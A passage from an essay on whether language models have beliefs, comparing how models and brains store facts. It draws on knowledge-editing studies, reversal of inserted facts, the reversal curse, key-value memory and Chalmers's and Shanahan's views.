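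The researchers then treat a table of weights in that layer, *W*, as an associative memory. It receives a pattern *k* for the Eiffel Tower and returns *Wk*, which leads to "Paris". They calculate a pattern *v* that would lead to "Rome" instead, and change the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ,

where *u* is a pattern chosen so that *u*·*k* = 1. The layer now returns *v* when it receives *k*. For any other input *x*, its output changes by (*v* − *Wk*)(*u*·*x*), so an input that does not overlap with *u* gives the same output as before. The simplest choice for *u* is *k* divided by *k*·*k*. With the patterns from the four-unit network, an edit to the response to *a* would then leave the response to *b* alone, but would shift the response to the similar pattern *c* by half as much as the response to *a*.

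After such an edit, the model's outputs place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and include advice to fly there to see it. But the model does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to find a robust representation of the fact.

### What a successful edit shows about location

Editing a layer of a language model can change a fact the model states even if that layer did not store the fact. The edit adds information, which can override the original stored elsewhere. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues reported surprising differences between the layers where causal tracing locates a fact and the layers where edits succeed in changing it.

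Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading a successful edit can be. They used a model with 1,024 attention heads and a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed pattern to those heads' output. When Wang and Veitch did the same at 16 random heads, it often had no noticeable effect, which suggested that truthfulness was located in particular heads.

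They then used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model, but the best edits at random heads were often just as good. They also tried editing single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, 5 worked as well, and none of those 5 had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. This shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stored something. It does not show that ROME edits the wrong layer, because truthfulness is a general tendency and not a single fact.

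The same doubt applies to experiments in which mice freeze when light activates labelled neurons, and Robins's question about storage and retrieval is one form of it. These experiments had good controls, since the same light on other cells usually did nothing. But the controls correspond to Wang and Veitch's first test, which applied one standard treatment at different places. Editing random heads also had little effect until Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit. Someone who could design the ideal pattern of light for a random group of neurons might likewise be able to make a mouse freeze.

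Activating labelled cells with light gives somewhat stronger evidence of where a mouse stores a memory than editing a language model gives of where the model stores a fact. The mouse's own learning determined which cells were labelled, and the light only activated them, whereas a person editing a model calculates new content and writes it in.

### Reversing one edit among a hundred

Even if a fact has no particular location, researchers may be able to change it without changing others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* by putting 100 new facts into a model and then trying to reverse some of them without using the original model.

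The researchers split the edited weight table into a sum of simpler tables, each an outer product of two patterns. They worked on the largest of these, where earlier research had found most of the edited information. One such table may carry information about several facts, so deleting it whole would do too much damage. Instead, they trained the computer to shrink individual entries in the patterns until the model's answers about the selected facts moved back towards the original ones.

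In one example, an edit made GPT-2 XL, an older model, continue "Sal Mosca is incredible at" with "singing opera". Reversing the edit restored the original continuation, "what he does". The table below gives results for reversing 50 of 100 edits made with ROME. An answer counts as a match if the next token is the same.

| Model | Reversed facts that match the original model, before reversal | The same, after reversal | Other edits left unchanged |
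|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 90% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 28% | 76% | 84% |

Reversing a single edit usually did less damage to the other edits than reversing many. In one comparison with GPT-2 XL and a different editing method, 95 percent of the other edits survived when one was reversed, and 77 percent survived when 50 were. Edits spread over several layers were generally harder to separate. With one such method, reversing 50 edits in LLaMA3-8B restored 59 percent of the selected facts and preserved only 55 percent of the other edits.

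These results count against premise 2 of the parity argument, because the 100 facts shared the same weights and the researchers could still remove one and keep nearly all the others. However, editing methods had added each fact as a compact change to the weights. A fact that a model learns from thousands of sentences during ordinary training may be much harder to separate. Jiang and colleagues also limit their claim to a moderate number of edits.

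### Whether an edit reaches related facts

Anyone who learns that Anna married Carl will also conclude that Carl's wife is Anna. Language models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer questions that require "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated when a model can infer facts left out of its training. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained 27 small models on facts about who was whose husband, daughter and so on. For half of the families, they left out every fact about mothers and fathers, which a model could work out from the rest. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. Those that could were among the models trained with more pressure to keep their weights small.

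In the successful models, the researchers found a simple structure in the activations. Each relation had its own table of numbers, *M*, such that for a person *s* and another person *o*,

*s*ᵀ*Mo*

was close to 1 if the relation held between them and close to 0 if it did not. This makes reversing a fact easy, because *s*ᵀ*Mo* always equals *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*. The table for "husband", with its rows and columns swapped, therefore serves as the table for "wife". Multiplying the tables for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father".

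The researchers then edited the models to give a wife in one of the families a new husband, and checked what else had changed. The edit almost always worked, whether or not a model had the structure. In models with the structure, the new husband usually also became the father of her children, and unrelated facts were more likely to stay the same. In models without it, related facts almost never changed to match. Here too, edits carried over best in different layers (the first four) from those where the structure was clearest (6 to 9).

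Kim and colleagues did not test large models trained on ordinary text. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, give a reason to expect trouble in such models. When training changes the weights by a small amount Δ*θ*, a model's score for a sentence changes by about *φ*·Δ*θ*, where *φ* is a vector of how strongly the score responds to each weight. The vectors for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would have to point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, for every small change that raises the first score to lower the second by the same amount. In the models they measured, the cosine was about 0.85. If the two vectors have the same magnitude, the most efficient small change for raising the first score will raise the second by about 85 percent as much.

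They proved that no arrangement of this kind can guarantee that every small change carries over to facts that follow from two others, such as who someone's grandfather is. But they point out that a larger or better-chosen change may still work, as it evidently did in the family models.

People also sometimes fail to draw the consequences of a correction, as the readers of the warehouse story did. But a model that accepts that Carl is Anna's husband and then fails to name Anna as his wife is more like Mrs T, who could repeat a sentence about McKinley without knowing what followed from it. Such a fact is discrete, and it is easy to change on its own partly because so little depends on it, which is a weakness in a belief.

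### Structured activity from a shared store

One argument for stored, sentence-like beliefs was that people's active thoughts have structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found similar structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026).

If a network represented a sentence by adding up patterns for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. A code can avoid this by multiplying each word's pattern by a pattern for its role, such as subject or object, before adding. In the simplest case, with A as 1 and C as 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3). When McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations of networks, including seven language models, with patterns built by a rule of this kind, the outputs hardly changed. They could also move one word to a new role. For example,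 when a sentence described a clever doctor helping a lawyer, they could make a network respond as if the lawyer were the clever one.

These patterns are activations, so their human counterpart is an occurrent thought. The result doesn't show whether each fact has its own weights, but it does show that a network can produce structured activity from weights it uses for everything. This weakens the inference from structured thoughts in people to separately stored beliefs.

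### Recall with fixed weights

Models and brains differ most clearly in how recall affects what is stored. When a model answers a question, the computer calculates new activations but normally doesn't change the weights. In rodents, recalling a memory can make it modifiable, and synapses form and disappear even without recall.

Engineers run most current language models with fixed weights, but neural networks in general do not require this. Developers can resume training at any time, and some experimental networks adjust part of their weights with each input. A model with fixed weights can still use something it was told earlier in a conversation, because the text and the activations carry that information.

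The table compares models and brains on all four tests.

| Test | Language models | Strength of evidence | Brains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a fact | Tracing points to middle layers, but edits elsewhere can also work | Weak | Activating labelled cells brings back fears in mice, though one memory involves many regions | Moderate for fears in mice; very weak for facts in people |
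| Changing it alone | Researchers can reverse one inserted fact and keep most of the others | Strong for inserted facts; weak for facts from ordinary training | Mice can lose one of two fears that share neurons | Strong for clearly different fears in mice; weak for people |
| Carrying a change through to its consequences | Edits reach related facts in some small models and often fail to in others | Moderate | People often go on using a claim after accepting a correction | Moderate |
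| Keeping it the same during use | The weights do not change | Conclusive for models run in the usual way | Recall can weaken or alter some memories | Strong in rodents; weak in people |

Premise 1 of the parity argument requires a belief to have a lasting state behind it. A model's weights meet this requirement better than any part of a brain that researchers have studied. The warehouse picture of memory also fits the weights rather well, though it fits people poorly. Anyone who denies that models have beliefs therefore needs a reason other than the lack of a lasting state.

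However, a model may give different answers to the same question when the wording changes, so a fixed store does not guarantee a stable belief. Chalmers suggests treating such cases like those of people whom Schwitzgebel describes as in between believing something and not believing it.

### Memories with keys and lookup tables

How separately a network stores its facts depends partly on its design. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, discuss systems in which each memory has a key, used to find it, and a value, which is its content. The system compares a cue with every key and returns

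Σₙ *α*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v*ₙ is the value of memory *n* and *α*ₙ is larger the better its key matches the cue. Many systems exaggerate the differences between matches. In the four-unit network, the cue *a* matches *a* with a score of 4 and the similar pattern *c* with a score of 2, so *c* has a third of the total weight. If the system first raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, as language models do in their attention heads, the share of *c* falls to about 12 percent. Memories in such a system can be active largely one at a time, which is what Clouseau's case requires.

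Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex the values. This is close to indexing theory, but it adds that keys should be easy to tell apart and values should be accurate. Some of their evidence comes from birds that hide food, whose hippocampal cells had a distinct pattern for each of more than 100 hidden items, even when several were hidden in the same place. In another study, people learned where words had appeared. Over time they recalled fewer of the locations, but they recalled the remaining ones as precisely as before. This suggests that people lose access to such memories one by one rather than through a general blurring.

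They also hold that there is no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses stored information. That may be right about much ordinary forgetting, but the Toyama experiment is evidence against it as a general rule, because light could not bring back the fear after the two drugs.

A theorem they cite appears to find separate memories even in ordinary networks. If training adjusts a simple layer step by step, its final weights are the starting weights plus one outer product for each training example. For a new input *x*, written as a row, the output is

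*xW*₀ + Σₙ (*x*·*x*ₙ)*e*ₙ,

where *W*₀ is the table of starting weights, *x*ₙ is the input from example *n* and *e*ₙ is the correction that the example caused. Each example then looks like a memory with its own key and value. But the computer keeps only the total, and many different sets of examples could have produced it, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. The memories are separate in the history of the training, not in the weights.

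DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Peking University have built a language model with a more literal form of separate storage. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a very large table of numbers inside the model that has little in common with labelled neurons. When the model reaches the end of a phrase such as "Alexander the Great", a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into addresses in the table. The model fetches the numbers at those addresses and adds them to its activations, reducing their influence if they do not suit the context.

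When the researchers switched off the whole table, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model had always had the table during training. That alone would not easily explain why performance fell so much more on the factual tests.

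The table separates knowledge from other abilities better than it separates one fact from another. Its entries belong to phrases, so what it stores for "Alexander the Great" has to serve many facts about him, rather like a concept cell. Different phrases can also share an address, but the designers reduced the harm by giving each phrase several addresses. If two phrases had one chance in 1,000 of sharing an address in each of two independent tables, they would share both addresses one time in a million. Engineers can make storage more separate than it was in Network A, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether deleting one entry removes one fact.

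### Reasons for and against saying that models believe

Chalmers locates a model's standing beliefs in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. He holds that a system can have beliefs without a built-in code of sentence-like symbols, and notes that Ramsey and colleagues disagree. He adds that even if people are networks of this kind, beliefs will remain central to how people explain one another. This is the parity argument in reverse, though he gives little support for it.

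He attributes beliefs mainly because they explain things. A complete account of a model's calculations might predict its next move in a chess game, but would not explain why it made the move. He determines what a belief is about from what normally causes the underlying state and what that state then causes. None of this requires each belief to have its own weights.

In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs", a weaker notion for people who think that only something with a mind can believe. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his explanation of the term. Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretivists define belief, so that what a model quasi-believes depends on how best to interpret its behaviour, but he presents this only as the meaning of a new term. Researchers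 can therefore discuss what a model quasi-believes without first agreeing on what belief is. The term does not answer eliminativists, who can accept that it is useful to interpret behaviour as if there were beliefs and still deny that there are any.

One of Chalmers's proposals does depend on functional discreteness. He would like researchers to build a system that logs a model's beliefs and goals as they become active and, ideally, records which ones led to which others. For Clouseau, the log would have to show whether he relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel. If everything a model had stored contributed to every answer, the log would have no particular beliefs to record as the reasons for an answer.

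In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more like people than they are. Some readers took him to mean that a system that predicts the next word cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he was writing about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not about what models really are.

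Shanahan ranks systems by how well the word "belief" suits them. It suits a bare model least, since the model does nothing until someone builds it into a program. A chatbot does behave in some way, but it cannot check whether a pot on the stove is full and change its answer if the pot is empty. He thinks the word properly applies where a system can make this kind of check. It suits systems better as they gain the ability to see images, look things up and run programs, and best when they control a body. Many systems now do several of these things, so by his standard the word needs fewer qualifications than it did in 2022.

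These reasons don't depend on how a model stores information, because the same weights could sit unused on a disk or help control a robot that checks the pot. Shanahan also urges caution because models work so differently from people internally, but he does not mention shared storage as a difference. Someone could accept everything he writes about belief and still reject the argument that Ramsey and colleagues based on Network A.
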